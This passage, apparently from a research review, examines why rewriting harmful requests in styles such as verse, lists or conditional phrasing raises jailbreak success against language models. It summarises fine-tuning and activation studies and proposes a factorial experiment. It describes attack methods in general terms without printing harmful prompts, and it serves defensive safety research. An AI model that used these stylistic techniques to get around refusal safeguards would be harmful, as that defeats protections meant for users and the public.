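Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for style association in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They noticed that many requests in standard safety tests already contain a style pattern, such as a demand for a list or an article. They had GPT-4o cut each request down to its core harmful phrase, using only words from the original, and checked the results with a second model and a manual sample. They then gave both versions of 2,134 requests to 36 models dating from 2023 to early 2025.

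Attack success was higher with the style pattern in 32 of the 36 models. It rose most in Mistral's models and rose only slightly or fell in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. Two other judge models gave similar results.

However, removing the pattern changes more than style. It often leaves a bare phrase that doesn't ask for anything in particular, so a model may be less likely to write a detailed answer. Some shortened versions also lose details, such as a restriction on equipment. Part of the increase could therefore come from turning a phrase into a proper request.

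Xiao and colleagues also compared the increase with attention. For each model except GPT-4o mini, they took the average attention to the style tokens and subtracted the average attention to the harmful ones. Models with a larger difference tended to have larger increases in attack success, with a Spearman correlation of 0.456. (This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1.)

The correlation is moderate and doesn't show that attention caused the increases. Models from one developer tend to resemble each other, with Mistral generally high on both measures and Gemma low, so the 35 models provide fewer than 35 independent comparisons. Another difference between developers, such as the amount of safety training, could affect both measures. The correlation also disappeared in two of the seven test sets.

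The length of the style pattern had a correlation of only 0.129 with the increase for individual requests, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation. This is further evidence against the version of attention dilution in which extra words simply thin out attention.

### Common styles and rare styles

If association makes a style risky, the patterns that raise attack success should be common in the data used to train the model to follow instructions. Xiao and colleagues checked this for OLMo, a family of open models with public training data. Patterns that raised attack success shared more two-word sequences with the instruction-training data than patterns that didn't. We would not expect this from the rarity account alone.

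Their test of six invented style instructions is evidence against the helpful-data explanation. They attached each instruction to 50 harmful phrases and measured the average change in attack success across the 36 models, before any fine-tuning. The increase was 1.5 percentage points for lists, 3.5 for code, 5.1 for legal documents, 10.2 for poems, 13.4 for news stories and 28.7 for Shakespearean English. Lists are presumably the most common of these styles in ordinary instructions, and Shakespearean English one of the rarest. If frequency in helpful data were enough to make a style risky, lists should have produced one of the largest increases.

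The refusal share could reconcile the two results. Lists may also be common in refusal data, because many harmful requests in training ask for steps or methods. Counting refusals by style in OLMo's data would test this better than measuring how often a pattern appears overall.

Evidence on grammatical form more clearly supports the explanation that a style is risky because refusal data lack it. For example, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) trained some models to refuse harmful questions and others to refuse harmful instructions. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions.

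Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, tested the same idea more thoroughly. They rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and gave them to 16 open models, with ten attempts per request. The conditional form was the most successful attack in every model, raising attack success by 15 to 71 percentage points over the original commands. The open post-training datasets they examined were heavily skewed towards commands. Making the training data's syntax more varied cut the worst-case attack success rate from 85% to 8%.

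These results are hard to explain with a simple association account. Commands are the most common form in the data as a whole, so they must also be common among harmless requests, yet models refuse harmful commands most reliably. The refusal share can still explain this if, in the data, a larger proportion of commands than of conditional requests end in refusal.

Klerings and colleagues also found a feature in the activations of Gemma-2 2B, a small model from 2024, that responds to commands. When they amplified it, the model refused all the harmful non-command requests it had answered before, compared with only 18% when they amplified random features. Amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the borderline harmless requests it had answered. When they suppressed the feature on harmful commands, the model gave harmful answers in only 8% of cases.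 The form of a request therefore contributes to refusal in this model, but recognizing harm is usually enough for the model to refuse without it.

Shaib and colleagues found mixed evidence in OLMo-2-7B that a style's refusal share predicts how often the model refuses. Adding an instruction pattern from a dataset without refusals cut the refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%, as predicted. But adding a pattern from mathematics data, which presumably contains few refusals, raised the rate to 48%.

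### Adding harmless examples in one style

Comparing existing styles can't show whether helpful examples caused the vulnerability, because styles differ in many other ways. Xiao and colleagues therefore changed the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model that already had safety training, on 1,000 harmless instructions with answers written by GPT-4o.

Each instruction had six versions: the original, one with its style removed, and four that asked for a list or a poem at either the beginning or the end of the instruction. For each style, they made training sets in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the instructions had the style and the rest had none. The subjects of the instructions stayed the same. They then tested the models on all 2,134 harmful requests in each of the six versions.

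Fine-tuning on harmless data raised attack success whatever the style, but the increase was largest when the training and test styles matched. Replacing more of the styled instructions with unstyled ones removed much of this increase. Whether the style came at the beginning or the end of the instruction made little difference. The pattern was the same in tests with news stories and legal documents.

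The comparison between matching and other styles is essential because harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety for reasons other than a style match. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that harmless fine-tuning weakened safety in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. A general loss of safety should affect all the test styles, so it can't explain why the matching style was worst.

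A style's rarity in refusal data can't explain the extra increase either. The researchers had filtered safety-related answers out of the fine-tuning data, so the number of refusals in each style stayed the same while the number of helpful answers changed. This is the best evidence that helpful examples can make a style risky.

The model also seems to have learned to recognize the requested style rather than a fixed phrase. After fine-tuning on requests for lists, attack success rose substantially even for harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. It rose much less for harmful requests that shared an opening word with the fine-tuning requests but didn't ask for a list.

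### Fifty refusals in the same style

Xiao and colleagues then tested a defence called SafeStyle, which adds a few refusals of harmful requests written in the same style as the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned on 10,000 harmless instructions in one style and compared three options: no refusals, 50 refusals in the mixed styles of an existing safety dataset, and 50 in the matching style. The paper reports changes on a scale from 0 to 1, so its +0.394 for poems means an increase of 39.4 percentage points. These are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, on harmful requests in the trained style:

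| Trained style | No refusals | 50 in mixed styles | 50 in the matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

For poems, 50 refusals in the matching style lowered attack success by 18.1 points more than 50 refusals in mixed styles. Both training sets had the same balance between helping and refusing, so that balance can't explain the difference. The earlier experiment with past-tense requests varied the number of ordinary conversations, so it couldn't rule out that explanation in this way.

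The advantage of matching refusals doesn't distinguish between the rarity and association explanations, though. These refusals fill a gap in the refusal data, as the rarity explanation requires, but they also raise the share of poem requests that are refused in the training data from zero to about 0.5%. A share that small can't work by making the model refuse poems at random. More likely, the 50 examples teach the model that a request for a poem can still be harmful, and it uses its existing ability to recognise harm to decide which ones to refuse.

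Matching made almost no difference for lists, possibly because the mixed refusals already covered something close to a list. They came from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, whose harmful instructions include requests for step-by-step guides.

The model doesn't seem to have learned to refuse poems in general. On harmless requests for poems, its win rate against GPT-4o's answers rose by 16.6 points when it was trained with matching refusals and by 16.8 points when it was trained with none. A model that refused such requests would have done much worse. But these were ordinary requests, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would handle harmless requests for poems on alarming subjects.

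The Shakespearean results fit the rarity explanation better than the association explanation. Attack success on Llama fell 34.0 points below its level before fine-tuning, so the refusals must have repaired a weakness that was already there. In Qwen2.5-3B, 10,000 harmless Shakespearean examples with no refusals lowered attack success by 6.0 points, whereas association predicts an increase. A high starting rate would limit any increase but wouldn't explain a decrease.

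### From requests for poems to requests in verse

These experiments are less informative about literary rewrites than the word "poem" suggests, because most of the styles specify the form of the answer and leave the harmful words in place. A literary rewrite puts the request itself into verse and often replaces the harmful words with metaphors. A model that has learned to refuse a plainly worded request for a harmful poem may still fail to recognize a harmful request phrased as metaphor.

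The damage from fine-tuning also sometimes extended beyond the training style. Training Llama on legal documents without refusals raised attack success by 52.3 points on the original test requests, almost as much as on legal ones. Training on news stories raised it by 34.2 points on news-story requests but only 0.8 points on the original ones. Association explains the news result well, but training on legal documents must have had a broader effect.

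Matching the style of refusals to the fine-tuning data also matters less when those data are varied. On Dolly, a general set of about 15,000 instructions, the success rate of attacks on Llama rose by 41.6 points when the training data included no refusals. It fell by 3.7 points with refusals in their original styles and by 4.5 with refusals matched to the styles in Dolly. Most developers train on varied data, so the large advantage of matching on poems probably overstates what it would achieve in ordinary training.

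Lists may harm safety for reasons other than their style. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), fine-tuning on selected harmless examples raised the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5 from under 20% to over 70%, a larger increase than an openly harmful dataset of the same size produced. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, note that such selections consist mainly of lists. Safety was even worse when they fine-tuned on 100 examples from a single cluster of similar list requests, which suggests that uniformity itself weakens safety.

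*DataShield* (2026) identifies damaging examples by scoring how far each one shifts a model's activations in a direction linked to compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples left models safer than before. Counting styles would not reveal this difference between examples, since two examples formatted as lists can have very different effects.

Hsiung and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict SafeStyle. They safety-trained Llama 2 themselves on examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the data used for later fine-tuning. After the fine-tuning, the model was generally less safe if its safety examples had been similar, by up to 10.33 percentage points.

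The order of training may explain the conflict. In that study, most of the refusals came first, so later helpful examples that resembled them could overwrite what the model had learned. SafeStyle trains on refusals and helpful examples together, so the model has to learn what distinguishes them. The measure of similarity also used the model's activations at the end of each answer, so it reflected content as well as style.

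### Refusals and harmless examples in the same form

If the refusal share matters, a form that appears only in refusals should make the model refuse harmless requests that use it. Xue and colleagues found this with wording. Without harmless examples in training, their model refused nearly all the harmless requests built from the harmful ones.

Adding harmless examples with the same wording reduces this problem but can weaken refusal slightly. Attack success on one harmful test set was 8.0% with these examples and 1.4% with a large set of unrelated ones.

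The pattern also holds for disguised requests. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a Llama 2 model whose only safety data were refusals of disguised harmful requests refused 55% of harmless requests in the same form. A model whose data also included answers to disguised harmless requests refused about 3%.

Topic affects refusal in much the same way as form. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. On new pairs, refusal fell from 32.94% to 4.16% for the harmless requests but only from 91.88% to 87.72% for the harmful ones. Because both requests in a pair share a topic, the model can't use the topic to decide which to refuse and has to rely on whatever separates them. Training on pairs of harmful and harmless poems should likewise stop the model from using verse as a cue.

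The number of refusals is still only a rough guide. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on mathematics problems. A few examples from one dataset greatly reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With another dataset, more examples made safety worse, possibly because many were of poor quality. The share of refusals in such data would rise as the model became less safe.

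### How pretraining shapes later refusal

Both accounts start with the data used to train a model to answer and refuse, but pretraining may also affect how far refusal spreads. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of pretraining in tiny two-layer models that learned two tasks, copying either the first or the last symbol of a string. One group was trained on both tasks equally often throughout, while the other started with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an equal mix.

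The researchers then trained the models to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Models from the equal mix also began refusing the task they were supposed to keep doing, particularly early in this training, while models from the uneven mix rarely did.

The difference seems to come from how the models had organised the tasks internally. Disabling the second attention layer in the equal-mix models cut accuracy to 51.9% on one task and 42.9% on the other, so both tasks relied on that layer. Disabling the same layer in the uneven-mix models cut accuracy to 2.1% on one task but left the other at 99.1%.

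Bruijns and colleagues present this separation as an advantage because it reduces over-refusal, but it could be a disadvantage for stylistic rewrites. If a model handles prose and verse through separate mechanisms, refusal learned in prose may not transfer to verse, whereas it could if the mechanisms were shared. Two styles with the same share of refusals might then differ in risk because the model learned them at different times.

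That is speculative, and the researchers say it isn't clear how far their results apply to larger models. The comparison also has two weaknesses. Only 22 of the 100 equal-mix models learned both tasks well enough to include, compared with all 100 of the others. The uneven group's mix also shifted gradually from 90% to 50%, so it saw one task about 70% of the time overall, and the groups therefore differed in total mix as well as order.

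Larger experiments show that adding safety data during pretraining can help, though none of them varied style. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) cut attack success from 38.8% to 8.4% by adding refusals and rewriting harmful web text with explanations of the harm. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced such data in training 1.7-billion-parameter models.

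With ordinary text generation, the models that were safest straight after pretraining had received the safety data 20% or 60% of the way through it. Models pretrained only on safe text were the least safe. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) offers a possible reason. It found that models pretrained on more toxic text represented toxicity more clearly and were easier to steer away from it. A model may need training on harmful content to recognise what it should refuse. If so, it might also matter whether pretraining included harmful content in verse.

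A study of grammar shows that the training mixture can determine which rule a model learns. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both a shortcut based on word order and the correct rule based on sentence structure. Every model scored 100% on new examples of the same kind, whichever rule it had learned.

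Refusal data in plain prose are similarly ambiguous because they fit both the rule "refuse harmful requests" and the rule "refuse harmful requests in plain prose". A test in plain prose can't show which one the model learned. In the grammar study, none of the 50 models learned the correct rule without examples of a more complex sentence structure. With some mixtures of simple and complex sentences, models learned different rules in different runs, which might help explain why Chang and colleagues found different weak points in models with identical training data.

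The complex sentences came from outside the question task, in a separate exercise where the model only had to repeat a statement. If refusal works similarly, harmless examples elsewhere in the training data could determine whether the model also refuses harmful requests written in verse, even if the refusal data stay the same.

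## An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published study appears to vary the prompt, the training data and the model's activations on the same set of requests. The experiment proposed here would do so in three stages. Nobody has run it, and the invented numbers in its examples are labelled.

### What each explanation predicts

Distribution shift appears twice in the table because refusal could fail on verse either because training lacked refusals in verse or because the prompt lacks trigger words. Style association has its own row because it predicts that harmless training data will have a different effect.

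| Explanation | Prompt change that should restore refusal | Extra training that should restore refusal | Internal change that should restore refusal | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift (style missing from refusal data) | Turn the verse into prose | Refusals in that style | No clear prediction | Refusals in verse help no more than the same number in prose |
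| Distribution shift (trigger words missing) | Put the harmful words back | Refusals without those words, in any style | Probably the harmfulness signal | Putting the words back changes nothing |
| Mismatched generalization | Same as distribution shift | Same as distribution shift | Same as distribution shift | The model misreads harmless requests in the style |
| Competing objectives | Remove the added task | More refusals, in any style | The refusal signal | The task makes no difference, and the harmfulness signal disappears |
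| Style association | Turn the verse into prose | Refusals in that style | No clear prediction | Extra harmless requests in the style don't raise attack success |
| Attention dilution | Shorten the prompt or remove the words that draw attention | No clear prediction | Attention to the harmful words | Restoring that attention changes nothing |

One stage isn't enough because several rows share a prediction. Training on refusals in verse should help whether the style is missing from the refusal data or associated with harmless requests, so only the effect of harmless verse can separate those two explanations. Researchers should also write down the predictions, and the rule for interpreting each result, before collecting data. Chang and colleagues did this for their comparison of identically trained models.

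### Requests and outcomes

The experiment doesn't need new harmful prompts. Researchers could do most of the development work by teaching a model to refuse a harmless subject and then testing whether a change of style gets past that refusal. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, to refuse school mathematics, and it then refused 95.1% of the questions. Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can check whether the model understood a problem rewritten in verse without producing anything dangerous.

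A stand-in refusal taught in one short round of fine-tuning may be easier to get past than one from full safety training, and a stand-in mathematics problem has no harmfulness signal to restore. Researchers would therefore repeat the main comparisons on items from public safety tests that the model already refuses in plain prose. They would publish totals and keep the rewrites private.

Choosing items that the model has refused creates a small bias of its own, since some refusals happened by chance and won't recur. The experiment should therefore rerun the plain versions alongside the rewrites, as Zhang and colleagues did with their unedited prompts.

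Each answer needs one of three labels: refusal, harmful compliance, or neither. The third label covers misreadings and harmless paraphrases, and leaving it out can reverse a conclusion. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) tested requests translated into less common languages on three open models. The attack success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a judge model also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. Of the 50 selected answers from Vicuna, a 2023 model, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

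The judge should see the original plain request and the answer, but not the rewrite, so that it can't score verse more harshly than prose. People should also check a sample of answers from each condition, because the judge's error rate may differ across conditions.

### Sixteen versions of each request

In the prompt stage, researchers would vary four features independently, with two settings each:

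- form: prose or verse
- vocabulary: explicit harmful words or more neutral ones
- task: the bare request, or the request plus a text to interpret
- length: short or long

All combinations of these settings give 16 versions of each request. Existing ablations changed some of these features together. When Sorokoletova and colleagues added rhyme, for instance, they also had to replace harmful words. To avoid this, writers would choose the vocabulary before the form. They would drop a request from all 16 conditions if they couldn't produce every version, and would pad the long versions with neutral text in the same form as the rest of the prompt.

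Every harmful request would also have a harmless twin on the same topic, written in the same 16 versions. If a model refuses the harmless twin in verse, it is reacting to the form or the topic. The experimenters would have to check the twins too, because Chowdhury and colleagues found that one of their supposedly harmless requests was still harmful and another was malformed. Removing both changed none of their main estimates by more than 0.81 percentage points.

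The harmless twins also check comprehension. A request would enter the main analysis only if the model answered its twin correctly in all 16 versions. Because this rule favours easy requests, a second analysis would include every request. Nikolić and colleagues used a similar check when they reworded mathematics problems to mention alarming things. They also reworded each problem to mention harmless but equally out-of-place things, such as unicorns, and kept the problem only if the model solved that version.

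### Main effects and interactions

A factorial design like this one shows whether one feature's effect depends on another. Take only form and task, with these invented attack success rates:

| | No added task | Added task |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 5% | 20% |
| Verse | 15% | 60% |

Verse raises the rate by 10 points without the task and by 40 points with it, so its main effect is the average, 25 points. The task raises the rate by 15 points without verse and by 45 points with it, so its main effect is 30 points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of verse, 40 − 10 = 30 points.

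In this example, a gap in the refusal data could explain the 10-point effect of verse alone, and competing objectives could explain the 15-point effect of the task alone. Added together, these effects would bring the rate to only 30%. The other 30 points of the 60% rate appear only when verse and the task are combined, so neither explanation accounts for them on its own.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If the rate for verse with the task were 46% instead of 60%, verse would multiply the odds of an unsafe answer by about 3.4 with or without the task. There would then be no interaction on the odds scale, but the rates would still show an interaction of 16 percentage points. Researchers should choose a scale in advance and report results on both.

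Such interactions occur in practice. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of three parts of a role-play prompt: a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Each part had a larger effect when the other was present.

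Rates near 0% or 100% can hide an effect, as they may have in Kwon's comparison of requests with and without trigger words. A short pilot would identify models that refuse most plain requests and a moderate share of the verse ones.

### Five sets of extra training data

The prompt stage can show that verse weakens refusal on its own, but not whether this happens because the training data lacked refusals of requests in verse or because they contained a lot of harmless verse. Finding the cause requires further training, starting from a model whose data are public, and few models qualify. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) assessed what 41 model releases disclosed about pretraining. All 14 fully open releases met its standard for replicating the data, but none of the 27 that mainly released weights did.

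*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a good candidate, released with all its training datasets and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage of post-training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a similar release that could be used for replication. With such a model, researchers can first count the refusals and harmless answers in each style, then go back to an earlier checkpoint and rerun the later training with different safety data. Chang and colleagues did something close to this when they replaced one publicly available safety dataset with another of the same size and left the rest of the training unchanged.

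Every arm of the experiment would share the same general instruction data and the same basic set of plain refusals. The arms would differ only in 1,000 extra examples:

| Arm | Extra examples | If the style is missing from refusal data | If the style is associated with harmless requests | If only the balance of helping and refusing matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 1,000 refused requests in prose | Little change in verse | Little change in verse | Attack success falls in every style |
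| Styled refusals | 1,000 refused requests in verse | Attack success falls in verse | Attack success falls in verse | Same fall as with plain refusals |
| Styled harmless requests | 1,000 answered requests in verse | Little change | Attack success rises in verse | Attack success rises in every style |
| Both styled kinds | 500 refused and 500 answered, all in verse | Attack success falls in verse | Attack success falls in verse | Depends on the balance in the other data |
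| Plain harmless requests | 1,000 answered requests in prose | Little change | Little change in verse | Attack success rises in every style |

The last arm is a control. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal whatever its style, so the results support style association to the extent that fine-tuning on harmless verse weakens refusal more than fine-tuning on harmless prose.

The comparison between plain and styled refusals tests the balance explanation. Both arms contain the same number of refusals, so any extra improvement from the styled ones must come from something other than balance. Existing fine-tuning results suggest that matching the style helps. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on requests for lists or poems, refusals in the matching style fully preserved its safety in both cases, while refusals with the style removed did not. But they tested plainly worded requests for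 poems, not requests written in verse.

The arm that mixes styled refusals with harmless verse has half as many styled refusals as the arm with only refusals. If the mixed arm performs worse against harmful verse, that could be the reason. Another arm with 500 styled refusals and 500 plain harmless requests would separate the effect of harmless verse from the effect of fewer refusals.

Equal budgets should mean equal numbers of tokens and training steps as well as examples, because verse may be longer. The refusals also have to use the same wording in every arm, because Kim and Kim found that refusal wording affects over-refusal.

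### Tests on trained and held-out styles

Researchers would test every arm on harmful and harmless requests written in prose, in the trained style and in at least two held-out styles. The harmless requests and held-out styles would help show whether a model had learned to recognise harm, to refuse more requests of every kind or to refuse anything in the trained style.

The styles should swap roles, because one may be harder to defend against than another. If one group of models trains on verse and is tested on held-out folk tales, another should do the reverse. Xiao and colleagues report that their defence also worked on styles absent from its training data. A result like that would count against the narrowest version of the missing-style explanation, in which each style needs its own refusals.

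The experiment needs two measures of over-refusal, one using harmless requests in the trained style and the other using harmless prose requests that sound harmful. Averaging over-refusal with attack success would hide the trade-off between the two. For example, the safety tests in *Olmo 3* (2025) average refusals of disguised harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. A model that refuses everything and one that answers everything would both score 50% on that average.

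### Varying pretraining as well

Mismatched generalization is partly a claim about pretraining, so a stronger version of the experiment would vary how much of a style the model sees in pretraining separately from the style's share of the safety data. The simplest form has four groups:

| | No refusals in the style | Some refusals in the style |
|---|---|---|
| Style rare in pretraining | Few harmful answers, because the model misreads the requests | Few harmful answers |
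| Style common in pretraining | Many harmful answers | Few harmful answers |

These are the predictions of mismatched generalization. A high attack success rate in only the lower left group would support it, provided the harmless twins showed that models in the upper row struggled to understand the style. If those models understood the requests and refused them anyway, plentiful pretraining text in a style would seem to be part of the problem. If greater exposure lowered attack success, it would suggest that pretraining helps models extend refusal to the style.

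Removing all verse from a web-sized collection of text is probably impossible. An invented style, such as a word order that no ordinary document uses, would be easier to control. Researchers could add a known amount of harmless text in that style to the pretraining data.

Researchers wouldn't have to pretrain every model from scratch. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a family of models released with thousands of intermediate checkpoints, so the experimental groups could branch from one checkpoint and share most of their training. That saves money but tests only late exposure to the style. Bruijns and colleagues found that the timing of pretraining data affected how far refusal spread in tiny models, so researchers should also train a few small models on the style from the start.

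### Restoring one signal at a time

In the internal stage, researchers would give the model the same harmful request in prose and in verse, with the same neutral ending, and measure the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal and the model's attention to the harmful words. They would then raise each of these in the verse prompt to its level in prose, one at a time, and check whether the model refuses again. The attention test works only on verse that keeps the harmful words, which half of the 16 versions do.

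A useful score is the share of the lost refusals that an intervention brings back:

recovery = (refusal after the change − refusal in verse) / (refusal in prose − refusal in verse).

A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. Bruijns and colleagues used the same kind of score for accuracy, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses one for the model's preference between refusing and complying. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests in prose and 45% in verse, and restoring the harmfulness signal raises refusal in verse to 75%. Recovery is then 30/50, or 0.6. If a random change of the same size raises refusal in verse to 55%, its recovery is 0.2, so only the remaining 0.4 is evidence about harmfulness.

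The three interventions are most informative together:

| Restore attention | Restore the harmfulness signal | Restore the refusal signal | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal returns | Refusal returns | Refusal returns | Low attention kept the model from recognising the harm |
| No change | Refusal returns | Refusal returns | The model missed the harm for another reason, such as missing trigger words |
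| No change | No change | Refusal returns | The model recognised the harm, but this didn't lead to refusal |
| No change | No change | No change | The interventions were too weak or in the wrong place |

Restoring the refusal signal should make the model refuse under almost any explanation, because that signal comes just before the answer. This test is mainly useful for showing that the method can bring refusal back at all.

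The third row is consistent with both competing objectives and refusal training that did not generalise to verse. Combining this stage with the training arms could separate the two explanations. If the problem is the balance between helping and refusing, training on plain refusals should strengthen the refusal signal in verse about as much as training on styled refusals. If the model never learned to act on the harm it recognises in verse, styled refusals should strengthen the refusal signal more, even though the harmfulness signal was present from the start.

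Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest looking instead for a direction that represents poetic form and weakening it. If that restored refusal without changing the harmful vocabulary or the length, it would show that the model's representation of the style affects whether it refuses. It would not show whether the style mattered because it was rare in refusals or because it was common in harmless requests.

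### Controls for the internal changes

A large enough disturbance can by itself make a model refuse. In Kwon's tests of a different kind of attack, replacing the activation at the start of the answer with one typical of harmful prompts restored refusal in every case, but so did replacing it with one typical of harmless prompts. Adding only the harmfulness direction restored refusal 48% of the time, against an average of 14% for random directions of the same size. Individual random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so a study that used only one or two of them could have found the harmfulness direction much more effective than random, or less effective.

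A random direction of the same size as the refusal-related direction may disturb the model less. Zhang and colleagues had to make random directions 1.7 to 4.7 times as large before they disturbed the model's answers to harmless prompts as much as the refusal-related direction did. The experiment should therefore include random directions matched on size and others matched on disturbance, with dozens of each. For attention, the corresponding control raises attention to the same number of harmless words by the same amount.

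Researchers should compute the directions from one set of requests, choose the layer and strength on another, and report results only from a third. They should also check the effect on nearby prompts. *PatchBench* (2026) builds 29 nearby prompts around each failure: 19 harmful variants, five harmless prompts with the same structure, and five harmless prompts that reuse the alarming words. An intervention that restores refusal on the first group without increasing it on the other two is much better evidence than one that raises refusal on all three.

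A failed restoration is harder to interpret than a successful one. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, either to answer harmless multiple-choice questions or to withhold the answers, then copied activations between the two runs. Copying activations at a single position from the answering run into the withholding run made the model give the withheld answer every time at the best layers. Copying at a single position in the opposite direction never produced an explicit refusal, but copying at three positions did in 84% of cases.

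When Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three attention heads with outputs from a prompt without the role-play scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. The reverse replacement raised it by only 20.5 points. Researchers should therefore test every change in both directions, by restoring a signal in verse and lowering it in prose.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports that changing more layers or more tokens consistently restored more refusals. If the attention intervention covers one layer and the harmfulness intervention covers ten, the second may restore more refusals only because it covers more layers. All three interventions should cover the same layers and token positions where possible. Otherwise, researchers should compare them across a range of numbers of layers and positions chosen in advance.

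*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that harmful wrappers, the text that a jailbreak puts around a request, consistently drew attention, but no more when the model complied than when it didn't. Gentle changes to important attention heads had weak and inconsistent effects, although removing some heads entirely did reduce harmful compliance. Restoring attention to the harmful words might therefore do nothing simply because the method is too weak. That result would count against the dilution explanation only if lowering the same attention in prose had been shown to weaken refusal.

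In models that reason before answering, the change would have to stay in place while the model writes new reasoning. Otherwise the old reasoning could preserve the original outcome.

### How many prompts and training runs

Suppose researchers want to tell an attack success rate of 45% from one of 35%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The usual formula for the number of prompts in each arm is

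n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ = 0.45, p₂ = 0.35 and p̄ is their average, 0.40. This gives about 376 independent prompts per arm, far more than the 30 pairs per feature in the ablations of verse.

A factorial design uses prompts efficiently for main effects, because every prompt helps estimate all of them. Half of the 16 conditions are in verse and half in prose, so 752 prompts, or 47 per condition, would be enough to detect a ten-point main effect of verse. Detecting an interaction in which two effects differ by ten points would take about 3,000 prompts, or roughly 750 in each of four groups.

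These figures assume that each prompt comes from a different request. Using the same requests in all 16 versions usually reduces the number needed, because each request is compared with itself, but the analysis then has to account for the pairing.

Several answers to one prompt provide less information than single answers to several prompts. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them carry as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent answers. At that correlation, ten answers to each of 38 prompts would carry as much information as about 69 independent answers, although the total of 380 would be enough for one arm if they were all independent.

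The training stage also needs several runs per arm. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in how often their models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular pretraining run, and 19% to the order of the examples in later training. The ranges around these estimates are wide, but even the smallest share is too large to ignore.

Suppose attack success varies between otherwise identical training runs with a standard deviation of five points. With one run per arm, the difference between two arms has a standard error of about seven points from this source alone, and testing on more prompts wouldn't reduce it. Detecting a ten-point difference with a standard t-test would take about six runs per arm, so five arms would need 30 training runs. All 30 could start from one pretrained model, but the conclusion would then apply only to that model.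 Repeating the main arms from a second pretraining run would test whether it holds more widely.

### Causes that the experiment could not separate

More than one cause may be enough on its own to defeat refusal. Suppose the attack success rate is 5% for plain prose, but 60% for verse, for prose with an added task, and for verse with the task. Removing either the verse or the task from the full rewrite leaves the rate at 60%, because the other is still there. Someone who tested only removals would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

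Verse and the task might each be enough to produce the full rewrite's 60% rate, which philosophers call overdetermination. The factorial design would detect this because it includes them separately as well as together, but it couldn't determine how much of the 60% is due to each. The same thing can happen inside the model. If a rewrite weakens two signals that refusal depends on, restoring only one won't restore refusal, so researchers should also restore signals in pairs.

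The answer could also differ between models. Chua and colleagues found that different attacks weakened the harmfulness and refusal signals in different combinations within one model, so even one model may not have a single mechanism. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* argues that the post-training method determines which internal components produce refusal. Two developers' models could then be equally vulnerable for different reasons, and a result from one open model would only suggest a hypothesis about the other.

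Outsiders could run only the prompt stage on closed models. This stage could show that verse matters more than length in a particular commercial system, but the system may include separate filters, and its training data are unknown. Only the developer could count the refusals in verse, retrain the model with more of them and examine what changed inside it.
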